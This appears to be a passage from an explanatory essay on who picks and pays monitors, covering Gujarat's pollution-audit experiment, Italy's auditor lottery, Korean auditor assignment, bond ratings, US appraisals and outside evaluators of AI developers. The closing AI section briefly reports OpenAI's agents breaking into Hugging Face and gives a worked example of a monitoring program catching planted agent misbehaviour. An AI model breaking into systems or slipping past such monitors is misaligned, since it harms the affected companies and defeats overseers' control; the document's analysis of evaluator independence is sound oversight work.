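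The board thought the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them. Manufacturers then went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the board did nothing with the audits. They lost in 2010, when the court ordered the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### What the researchers changed

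Working with the board, the researchers started from its list of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They identified 633 that seemed to need an audit and assigned half of them to a new system by lottery. They then collected more details and dropped the plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. This left 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one.

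Dropping plants after a lottery can make the groups less comparable, but the two groups here still looked similar. The only clear difference was that fewer plants in the new system had a bag filter, which removes dust from exhaust gases.

The new system changed four things:

- A lottery picked the auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor earned a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
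- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the last rule, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

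More audit firms volunteered than were needed, so the researchers assigned plants to firms at random, in proportion to each firm's number of teams. Firms could use their spare teams to work for plants in the old system. In the first year 9 of the 42 active firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did.

### Measuring the true emissions

The back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods. In the new system, half of their visits came within 10 days of the auditor's. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers didn't share those results with the board or use them to set anyone's pay.

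Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and a back-checker's proves little. But honest auditors' readings should be too high about as often as too low, and their average should be close to the back-checkers' average.

A bigger worry is that plants in both the old and new systems knew when the auditor was coming. A plant could have run its filters that day and switched them off afterwards, which would make an honest auditor look corrupt. But since plants had this notice under both systems, it can't easily explain a difference between them.

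### What the auditors reported

The limit for dust and other particles in boiler exhaust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. These auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

The back-checkers also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Bribes to protect dirty plants wouldn't explain this, since they give an auditor no reason to make clean plants look worse. But an auditor who hadn't measured anything might write down a figure just under the limit for clean and dirty plants alike. The old system therefore seems to have made auditors less likely to detect pollution, as well as less likely to report it honestly.

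The pattern held across the eight pollutants in the main analysis. The figures below combine the researchers' estimates from the end of the second year.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess of clean readings from auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

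The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. The standard error is 3.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 31 points.

Under the old system, auditors reported violations about 35% as often as back-checkers found them (15.5 / 44.3). Under the new system, the figure was about 86% (33.1 / 38.5). If auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, these percentages estimate the chance that an auditor would both detect a violation and report it, which is the chance that matters for deterrence.

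Auditors in the new system still misreported some results. They put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. For water pollutants, the share of readings they reported as compliant was about 11 percentage points too high.

Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. But the two groups filed at similar rates, and the estimated drop in false reports was still 19 percentage points when the researchers gave more weight to plants that resembled the non-filers.

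### The same auditors under both systems

The new system could have produced better reports simply by attracting better auditors. Suppose honest auditors report violations in 40% of readings and lax auditors in 10%. If the honest auditors all volunteered for the new system and the lax ones stayed in the old, the new system would look far more accurate even if no auditor had changed its behaviour.

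Duflo and colleagues therefore compared the reports that the same audit firm wrote under each system. Readings from plants in the new system were 18.0 percentage points less likely to show compliance (standard error 2.2). The gap was 15.1 points across all audit firms, so the result doesn't seem to come from the new system recruiting better auditors. The firms could report violations, and did so far more often when the plants they audited had not hired them.

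This comparison has two weaknesses. A firm could employ several teams and might have sent its most careful one to the plants where it expected back-checks. The comparison also uses what auditors reported rather than how accurate their reports were. When the researchers measured the gap between audits and back-checks within the same firm, it was still smaller under the new system, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

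Incentives mattered, but auditors also differed in quality. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors in this market performed well. These auditors also seemed to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. As in the signalling argument, a plant with little to hide may have hired a trustworthy auditor to avoid the board's attention. But cleaner plants would receive fewer penalties whoever audited them, so their auditors' reputations may not have protected them.

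### Which plants cut their emissions

The researchers surveyed emissions about six months after the last audits, including at plants that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste received no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

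Most of the fall was in water pollution (0.30 standard deviations, standard error 0.16). The estimate for air pollution was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants, which makes the evidence on air sound stronger than it is.

A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also affect the result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations (standard error 0.06). They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also very high.

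The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Emissions seem to have fallen mainly among the dirtiest fifth of plants, many of which presumably stayed above the limit.

The board's penalties can explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the board usually sent a letter or a citation. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of these cases. It took one of these two harsher steps over 70% of the time when a plant was at more than 10 times the limit.

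Suppose cleaning up costs any plant 30, and the penalty is 20 for a slight violation and 60 for an extreme one. If auditors report 35% of violations, the expected penalties are 7 and 21, so neither violator cleans up. If they report 86%, the expected penalties rise to about 17 and 52, so only the extreme violator cleans up.

More accurate audits can reduce pollution this way only if plants expect the regulator to act on them. Gujarat's plants had reason to expect this, even though the board had neglected the old audits. In the year before the experiment, the board had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits.

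### Four changes at once

The experiment tested the four changes as a package. Plants in the new system could no longer pick, pay or dismiss their auditors, and auditors also faced back-checks and, later, were paid for accuracy. The 80% fall in false reports is the combined effect of these changes, and the main comparison doesn't show how much of it came from taking away the plant's choice.

The researchers didn't have enough plants to test each part of the reform separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor that faced back-checks but still depended on plants for work would profit from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor on the old fee couldn't afford to take the measurements, and one on a higher fee without back-checks could skip them and keep the money.

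The accuracy pay is the easiest part to examine because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling slowly, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay started (standard error 0.09). Reports in the old system didn't jump. This suggests that the accuracy pay made auditors more truthful even with the other changes already in place.

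However, the researchers didn't randomise this change. They also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year work and reassigned the plants, either of which could have affected the reports. They had no back-checks from the old system in the first year, so they had to infer better accuracy from higher readings. The formula was also flawed because it let positive and negative errors cancel out in the average, so an auditor could offset an understated reading by overstating another.

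Back-checks alone may also have improved reporting. When back-checkers visited one of an audit firm's clients in the old system, the firm's reports on other plants in that system became more accurate, perhaps because it realised that someone might check those too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The old system was a particularly bad example of letting agents choose their monitors. Audits sold for less than they cost to do, and the regulator hardly read them. Assigning auditors also did little to weaken detection, because measuring smoke and waste water is a standard procedure that doesn't require years of knowledge of the plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, may need assignments longer than a year. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large auditors, though they doubt reputation is enough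 without regulation.

### What it cost

The new fee was about 21,000 rupees ($420) higher than the average plant had been paying. Taking real readings cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, because of travel, sampling and laboratory charges. The average auditor who switched to real readings therefore made less profit, so the higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the honest reports. The accuracy pay did not raise the average fee, because lower payments to less accurate auditors covered the bonuses.

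Duflo and colleagues put the cost at around $1,300 per plant, counting the audits, the back-checks and the equipment that plants installed to reduce pollution. They estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, for a net gain of $6,000. They warn that these figures are far from definitive, because the value they assign to reducing pollution may be wrong for Gujarat and the costs leave out what plants spent on running their new equipment.

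### What the regulator did next

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they also needed permission from the High Court, which had created the audit scheme. The reform took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and J-PAL reports that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant.

The board left out the back-checks. According to 3ie, as of 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending academics to measure pollution again. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, but it suggests the board may have lacked money or staff, or existing auditors may have resisted.

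It is less clear what happened to the other financial incentives. The researchers' grant report, as copied by Grantome, describes central payment of auditors, while J-PAL mentions only that plants pay a fixed cost. ATIRA, one of the auditors, says the board sets its charges and considers quality and integrity when deciding how many clients to assign it. This could reward accuracy much as the bonus did, but without back-checks the board knows less about which auditors deserve more work.

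An assigned auditor can still take a bribe or skip the measurements, and either is harder to discover under the reformed system than it was in the experiment. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board hadn't published the reports or asked the auditors to supply the missing figures.

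These findings suggest that random assignment hasn't been enough to produce audits that the regulator can rely on, but they don't prove that the auditors were lenient. Readings from different days can differ even when both are accurate, and the plants included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the small textile plants in the experiment. The government also replied that the legal limits apply to the concentration of pollution, not the total amount.

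Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but didn't adopt them. As of 2019, plants there certified their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental auditors across India (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). One clause requires random assignment, but under another, an auditor's duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself. The rules leave auditors' fees, and how they are paid, to later guidelines.

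## Does it matter more who picks the monitor, who pays or who checks the work?

Plants in Gujarat lost the power to pick, pay and dismiss their auditors just as those auditors began to face back-checks, so nobody can credit the 80% fall in false reports to any one change. Other reforms have altered only one or two of these things. Italy, for example, began to draw municipal auditors by lot in thousands of towns.

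### Drawing town auditors by lot

Every Italian town must have an outside accountant audit its budget. The principal is the national government, which ends up responsible for the debts of towns that overspend, and the agent is the mayor. The auditors are mostly self-employed accountants who also work for private clients. They give written opinions on plans for borrowing and tax collection before the council votes, and they report to the National Court of Auditors, which can take a town to court.

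Until December 2012 the town council chose its auditor by majority vote, which in practice let the mayor choose. The auditor served for three years and could serve a second term. Then, under pressure from the European debt crisis, the government replaced the vote with a lottery. A computer draws three names for each post from a list of accountants, and the town must take the first who is eligible and willing.

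Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared the auditors that towns had under the two systems:

| | Chosen by the town | Drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Served a second term in a row | 57% | 1% |
| Lived in the town | 32% | 1% |
| Shared a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |
| Travel time from home | 17 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Experience as a municipal auditor | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
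| Experience as an accountant | 16.5 years | 17.0 years |

The reform didn't change how auditors were paid. Towns still hired them directly and named the fee in the letter of appointment, but national rules set a minimum and a maximum, which left mayors little room to reward a friendly auditor. It also added no back-checks and didn't change the auditors' duties.

Mayors could therefore no longer pick the auditor or renew the appointment. The lottery also opened the work to accountants without political contacts, and about 60% of those who joined the list had never audited a town.

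### Comparing towns as terms ran out

A town entered the lottery only when its existing auditor's term ended, at different times between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli used these dates to compare towns that already had an auditor chosen by lottery with towns still waiting for one.

Suppose one town's term ends in 2013 and another's in 2015. Between 2012 and 2014, the first town's budget improves by €20 per resident and the second's by €4. Anything that affected both towns, such as an economic recovery, should account for €4 in each, which leaves €16 as the effect of the new auditor.

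This works only if the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Mayors couldn't move the dates, and Vannutelli found no sign that budgets or debt repayments in the two groups were already changing at different rates. Larger towns tended to enter the lottery earlier, so she let trends vary with town size.

Her data cover 5,603 towns from 2007 to 2015. Having an auditor drawn at random improved the average town's budget balance by about €16 per resident. Her measure excludes grants from other levels of government, so it shows the average town with a deficit of about €195 per resident. The improvement closed 8% of that gap. Debt repayments rose by about 9%.

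Towns did this by collecting more property tax, not by cutting spending. Revenue from the tax, mainly on second homes and rented ones, rose by more than 20%, or about €30 per resident. Tax rates hardly changed, so towns seem to have started taxing property they had missed. The rise was larger where more homes were missing from tax declarations. Vannutelli suggests that mayors had tolerated evasion to avoid upsetting voters, until a stricter auditor made it harder to run a deficit.

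The rise in debt repayments is less impressive because new borrowing also rose by about 22%. If both percentages applied to the average town, it would have repaid about €6 more per resident and borrowed about €27 more. Vannutelli thinks towns used some of the new loans to replace older, more expensive ones. She also warns that borrowing trends already differed between the two groups before the lottery, so the 22% may be too high.

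The €16 estimate depends on the comparison used. It falls to about €9 if each region is allowed its own trend, and rises to about €30 if the comparison leaves out waiting towns that bordered a town with a drawn auditor. Those neighbours had also improved by about €10, perhaps because their mayors expected an auditor too. The direction of the effect is the same in every version, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

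### Picking and renewing

Even before the lottery, new mayors often inherited an auditor picked by the previous mayor, because mayors serve for five years and auditors for three. Vannutelli compared years when the mayor had picked the auditor with years when the auditor was inherited, at similar points in the election cycle. Budgets were about €7 per resident worse when the mayor had picked the auditor. Debt repayments were also slightly lower, though the evidence for that is weaker.

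This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of picking the auditor. The fees, duties and pool of local accountants were the same, and an inherited auditor might still hope that the new mayor would renew him. The effect was less than half that of the lottery. This could be because the lottery also ended renewals and brought in new people. But the two estimates come from different years and methods, so the difference between them is only approximate.

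Comparing auditors in their first and second terms gives some direct evidence about renewal. A first-term auditor had a reason to please the mayor, while a second-term auditor couldn't be renewed again. If the hope of renewal made auditors lenient, replacing first-term auditors should have helped more. Debt repayments rose by about 13% in towns whose last chosen auditor was in his first term, compared with about 6% where he was in his second. But budgets improved by about the same amount in both groups. A second-term auditor could still want a reputation for leniency, since other mayors might hire him.

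### Where the lottery helped most

If chosen auditors had been protecting mayors, the lottery should have made the most difference in towns where mayors had the most to hide. Vannutelli looked at three signs of this risk: the town's finances were poor before the reform, its last chosen auditor was born or lived there, and there was at least one police investigation for corruption between 2004 and 2013.

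| Sign of risk | Budget gain per resident without it | With it | Rise in debt repayments without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median on the same measure in 2011 | €11 | €23 | 4% | 14% |
| Local auditor | €10 | €11 | 9% | 16% |
| Corruption investigation | €16 | €12 | 6% | 24% |

Vannutelli concludes that the reform worked better where capture was more likely. The debt repayment figures support this, but the budget figures support it only for towns that started with poor finances.

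Town size may explain part of the corruption result. A large town is more likely to have had at least one investigation in ten years, and the lottery raised debt repayments much more in towns with over 5,000 people than in smaller ones.

Italian towns sometimes run up bills that nobody authorised in the budget, and they must formally recognise these debts before paying them. After the lottery, payments of such debts rose by about a quarter in towns with a corruption investigation and didn't clearly change elsewhere. Vannutelli attributes the rise to the new auditors forcing these towns to admit to old bills. If so, part of the benefit came from monitors who found more problems or were more willing to report them, and a town's accounts could look worse because they had become more accurate.

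### Strangers and experts

An auditor who lives an hour away is less likely to be friends with the mayor, but also less likely to know about local problems such as a half-empty new sports hall. In Italy, budgets improved by about €28 per resident in towns whose randomly drawn auditor lived at least an hour away, and by only about €5 in towns with a closer one. Towns got a near or distant auditor largely by chance, but remote towns must have drawn distant auditors more often, and remoteness could affect the result in other ways.

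Closeness may also weaken oversight when those being monitored didn't choose their monitor. Christofzik and Märtz (2026), in *Distance Matters*, studied a reform in the German state of Hesse that moved budget supervision for some towns from county politicians to neutral officials. After the reform, towns nearer the old supervisors cut short-term borrowing more than towns farther away, which suggests that those supervisors had been more lenient with nearby towns.

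Experience with town halls didn't seem to help much either. In Italian towns with fewer than 5,000 people, the lottery could draw either an experienced municipal auditor or a newcomer. Budgets improved by about €24 per resident under newcomers and by about €2 under experienced auditors. Perhaps years of working for mayors had taught the experienced auditors to be accommodating. Larger towns could draw only experienced auditors, and their budgets still improved by about €14 per resident, so newcomers can't explain all of the improvement.

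However, in the abstract of a later revision, Vannutelli reports that the gains increased with auditors' expertise and suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information. This can be reconciled with the result for newcomers, because they had spent as long in accountancy as the people they replaced. They could have been experts in accounts without knowing anything about town halls. The best monitor may be someone skilled who doesn't know the people being monitored.

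### Why another study found the opposite

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same lottery and found that it worsened towns' reported budgets by about €34 to €42 per resident. Towns also failed slightly more of the official tests for financial distress. Barone and colleagues argue that chosen auditors had been helping to disguise bad finances and that auditors drawn by lottery did not, so they don't conclude that the lottery harmed the towns.

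They looked for disguised figures using *Benford's law*, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. About 30% of such numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, whereas people who invent figures tend to spread the digits more evenly. After the lottery, towns' accounts moved closer to the pattern in central and southern Italy, where towns had reappointed 65% of their auditors, compared with 46% in the north. But the change was only about 3% of the average gap between the accounts and the pattern, and there was no effect across the country as a whole.

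The two studies disagree mainly because they use different comparison groups. Barone and colleagues compared towns that adopted the lottery with towns in five Italian regions that have special autonomy and didn't have to adopt it. Vannutelli left those regions out because they set their own fiscal rules. If a change in those rules improved budgets in Sicily, one of the five, budgets in the lottery towns would look worse by comparison even if they hadn't changed.

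Barone and colleagues' own figures point to this explanation. They split one of their estimates, a fall of €26, into its parts. Comparing towns that joined the lottery at different times gave a rise of about €13, while comparing them with towns in the autonomous regions gave a fall of about €86. The first comparison had a weight of 60% and the second 40%, so

$$0.6 \times 13 - 0.4 \times 86 \approx -27,$$

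which matches the total apart from rounding. Almost all of the increase in financial distress came from the autonomous regions too. When Vannutelli added those regions to her own data, she also got a fall.

The comparison among lottery towns partly uses towns that had already joined as a benchmark for those joining later, which can mislead if the effect changes over time. It showed a rise, but under two stricter definitions of which towns had joined, it showed falls of €7 and €12. The overall fall is also sensitive to extreme values, shrinking to between €9 and €15 without the top and bottom 1% of towns.

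In towns with more than 15,000 people, only the distress measure got worse, while budgets improved by €23 to €36 per resident. Barone and colleagues nevertheless say the results for these towns also support their main finding.

Vannutelli's comparison is more convincing because it uses towns under the same national rules. But Barone and colleagues are right that honest accounts can look worse, which also affects Vannutelli's results. If drawn auditors made towns report more of their spending, the real improvement in budgets was larger than €16. The extra property tax is easier to trust because towns collected the money as well as billing for it. Neither study had anything like Gujarat's back-checks, so neither can cleanly separate a change in mayors' conduct from a change in what auditors let them report.

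### Six years of choice and three of assignment

Under South Korea's system, in place since 2020, a listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, then the financial regulator assigns it one for three. The company pays the auditor in both periods.

The rule could improve the work of both the chosen auditor and the assigned one. An auditor in its sixth year can't keep the client, so it loses little by reporting a problem, much like an Italian auditor in his second term. It also knows that a successor it didn't pick will soon examine the same books.

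Its main cost is that auditors keep having to learn about new clients. In the example used earlier to explain DeAngelo's theory, an auditor's first year with a client cost 160 and each later year cost 50. If auditors charge a constant fee $f$ and break even over $T$ years at a discount rate of 10%, then

$$f = 50 + \frac{110}{1 + \frac{1}{1.1} + \dots + \frac{1}{1.1^{T-1}}}.$$

The fee is 60 if the client stays forever, 73 if it stays for six years and 90 if it stays for three. Assigning an auditor for three years would therefore cost 50% more than a permanent relationship, even if the auditor did no extra work and had no extra bargaining power. In practice, the auditor may have a lot of extra bargaining power, since the company can't switch to another one. The example probably overstates the cost if, as Simunic and Stein suspected, learning about a client costs less than DeAngelo assumed.

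Korean audit fees rose steeply after the new rule, but the same overhaul of audit law introduced standard hours for each audit, which would have raised fees anyway.

The evidence on quality comes mostly from an older Korean policy, under which the regulator assigned auditors to companies whose accounts worried it. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, found that companies with assigned auditors made less use of accounting adjustments that let managers inflate profits. But these companies knew the regulator was suspicious of them, and that alone might have made them careful. The newer rule covers healthy companies too, so the older results may not apply to it.

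Korean businesses have lobbied against the rule because of its cost. The regulator kept the rule in 2023, partly because there was too little data to judge its effects. In 2024, the regulator announced that companies with especially good audit oversight could postpone their assigned period.

### When the rated company starts to pay

Credit ratings offer a test of whether it matters who pays, with less change in who does the monitoring. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

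Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After issuers started paying, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the bonds in the comparison, the rise can't come from issuers hiring only the agency that would rate them higher.

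The rise in S&P's ratings was concentrated among bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. This doesn't prove that the new ratings were too high, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 and then corrected itself. But a general correction wouldn't obviously be concentrated in those bonds.

Paying the monitor can also give the payer some of the other powers. After the 1974 switch, issuers could threaten not to pay next time, which gave them some influence over renewal. Paying doesn't always bring that influence. Italian towns still paid their auditors after 2012, but the fee hardly depended on the mayor and the next appointment didn't depend on him at all.

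### A barrier inside the lender

Before granting a mortgage, an American lender has an appraiser estimate the house's value, so that it doesn't lend more than it could recover by selling the house. But loan officers and mortgage brokers were often paid a commission only if the loan went through, and they could send work to appraisers who reliably gave high enough estimates. Whoever ended up owning the loan bore the losses. This was often Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

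Under the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stopped buying loans in May 2009 if someone with a stake in closing the deal had picked the appraiser. Lenders could still order their own appraisals, but only through staff outside sales or an outside firm. Many used appraisal management companies, which hire the appraiser and keep part of the fee. The code therefore took the choice away only from the people who earned commission, not from the lender itself. It also required lenders to test a random 10% of their appraisals, or another statistically significant share, for example by ordering a second appraisal.

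Ding and Nakamura (2016), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal and Mortgage Outcomes*, found that the code made inflated valuations less likely. It also led to significantly more low valuations and made it harder to get a mortgage to buy a home, at a time when the housing market was already weak.

A low valuation may be accurate, or the appraiser may not know that houses on one side of the railway line are worth more than those on the other. Appraisers and estate agents complained that management companies sent people who charged little and didn't know the area. Both groups had an interest in complaining, since the companies took a share of appraisers' fees and low valuations stop sales. But the complaint is plausible, because a house's price depends on its street, so valuing it takes more local knowledge than checking a town's accounts.

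### The reforms compared

| Reform | Powers that changed | What improved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experiment | Plants lost picking, paying and dismissal; auditors faced back-checks and later earned more for accuracy | False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and pollution fell | About $1,300 per plant |
| Italian towns | Mayors lost picking and renewal; pay and checks stayed the same | Budgets by about €16 per resident, and property tax revenue by over 20% | Less municipal experience and longer journeys; no change to fee rules |
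| Korean companies | Companies lose picking and renewal for three years in nine but still pay | Accounts looked more cautious under an older form of assignment; the effect of the newer rule is unclear | Higher fees, partly from other rules, and repeated learning |
| S&P ratings | Issuers took over payment from investors | Nothing clear; ratings rose most where S&P had most to gain | Probably some loss of candour |
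| American appraisals | Commission earners lost picking; lenders kept it but had to test a sample of appraisals | Fewer inflated valuations | More low valuations, and mortgages were harder to get |

We can't rank picking, paying and checking from these results, because no reform compared them in the same market and €16 per resident isn't comparable to a rise in bond ratings. The results do suggest that removing one source of influence can help even when others remain. Italian towns improved even though they still paid their auditors. Ratings seem to have become more generous when issuers began to pay, even though the same agency issued them.

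Who pays probably matters more when the fee can change with the result. An Italian mayor who paid a nearly fixed fee to an auditor he couldn't rehire had little to offer in return for a good result, while a bond issuer with more bonds to sell could offer a lot of future business.

We can learn less about checking from these reforms. Italy introduced its lottery without back-checks. The American code made lenders test a sample of appraisals, but this rule began at the same time as the ban on commission earners picking the appraiser, so nobody can attribute the fall in inflated valuations to either one alone.

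The trade-off between independence and knowledge also varies by job. Assigning a stranger helps if the gain in candour outweighs the loss in detection. In Italy, the typical assigned auditor had almost four fewer years of municipal experience and came from 45 minutes further away, yet budgets still improved. The rules for town accounts are the same across most of the country, so a good accountant already knows most of what he needs. But an auditor can't learn a large company's books before arriving, and an appraiser from another city can't know every street. In jobs like these, a regulator can still take the choice away from the interested party, but it should expect to pay for longer assignments or for monitors who already know the field.

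## Who picks the outside evaluators of AI developers, and on what terms?

Developers of advanced AI models mostly pick their own *evaluators*, the outside bodies that test their models or review their safety evidence, and they can often do without any. In principal-agent terms, the developer is the agent and the principal is the public, which can't see how a company trains its models or how those models behave before release.

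The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, writes in its report on third-party assessments that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer decides which times and depths those are, and experts quoted in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, worry about evaluators' independence for this reason.

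An evaluator can sometimes test a model without the developer's invitation. METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 in its *Featured Research*. Nineteen were partnerships, and three had no company involvement. Those three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, has also evaluated DeepSeek's models. Anyone can pay to use the released versions of most leading American models, but only the developer can let an outsider test an unreleased version or read the training records.

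Taxpayers fund CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), so a developer can't cut their budgets, but these government evaluators have also relied on developers' consent to test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

### Who pays

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. Its donors include foundations, rich individuals and the UK's AISI. They committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR now also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers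 and supplied less than half of its funding.

Other evaluators have more money at stake. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess.

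The letter fits DeAngelo's theory of what a client is worth to an auditor. Suppose the evaluation earns Accenture 5 and the rest of its business with Anthropic earns it 95. A harsh report then puts all 100 at risk. Accenture's thousands of other clients might think less of it after a scandal, but few of them hire it to judge AI safety. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, also has customers to keep.

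### Testing a model and reviewing the evidence

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might act against their developers. In his notes on third-party risk assessment, he separates two jobs that people often confuse. *Fact generation* means producing new evidence. METR and the UK's AISI do this when they test a model for dangerous abilities. *Evidence analysis* means judging what the evidence implies about risk. METR did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic showed it a private version of the report.

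An evaluator can back-check a developer's measurements by running its own test, but usually not by reviewing them. A review can expose a bad argument, but it may miss an awkward result that the developer left out of the file.

Testers also need access to the right versions of a model, and until recently developers often gave them only the final one, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version couldn't have caught the underlying problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

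Shlegeris expects companies to produce most of the facts that matter, and outsiders to produce only a small part. He also doubts that one organisation should both produce facts and review them, since the two jobs take different skills. If he is right about who produces the facts, most outside scrutiny will be review, and a lot will depend on whether reviewers can look for evidence beyond what they are given.

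The Frontier Model Forum instead divides the work into "confirmation", which checks the developer's own work, "robustness", which applies the evaluator's methods, and "supplementation", which lends the developer expertise or staff. Re-running a developer's test counts as confirmation, although it produces new facts. A repeat can catch a coding mistake or an invented result, but it will be too easy if the original test was. To find that out, the evaluator has to question the test's design or write its own test.

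### Conclusions drawn from private facts

Much of the best evidence about a model is a trade secret. An evaluator can get around this by seeing the secret and publishing only the conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", meaning that the report's conclusion relies on facts the report leaves out. He doesn't intend the term as an insult.

Suppose a developer uses a program to catch its AI agents misbehaving. An evaluator plants 50 bad actions, the program catches 45, and the evaluator concludes that the program is reliable. A reader who sees these numbers might disagree, because a program with a 90% chance of catching each bad action has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The reader might also object that the planted actions were too obvious. Someone who sees only the word "reliable" can't raise either objection, and has to trust the evaluator's judgement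 as well as its honesty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic started the process. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. It let METR share its broadest conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

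In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. The second reason is good if it applies to most of the redactions, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

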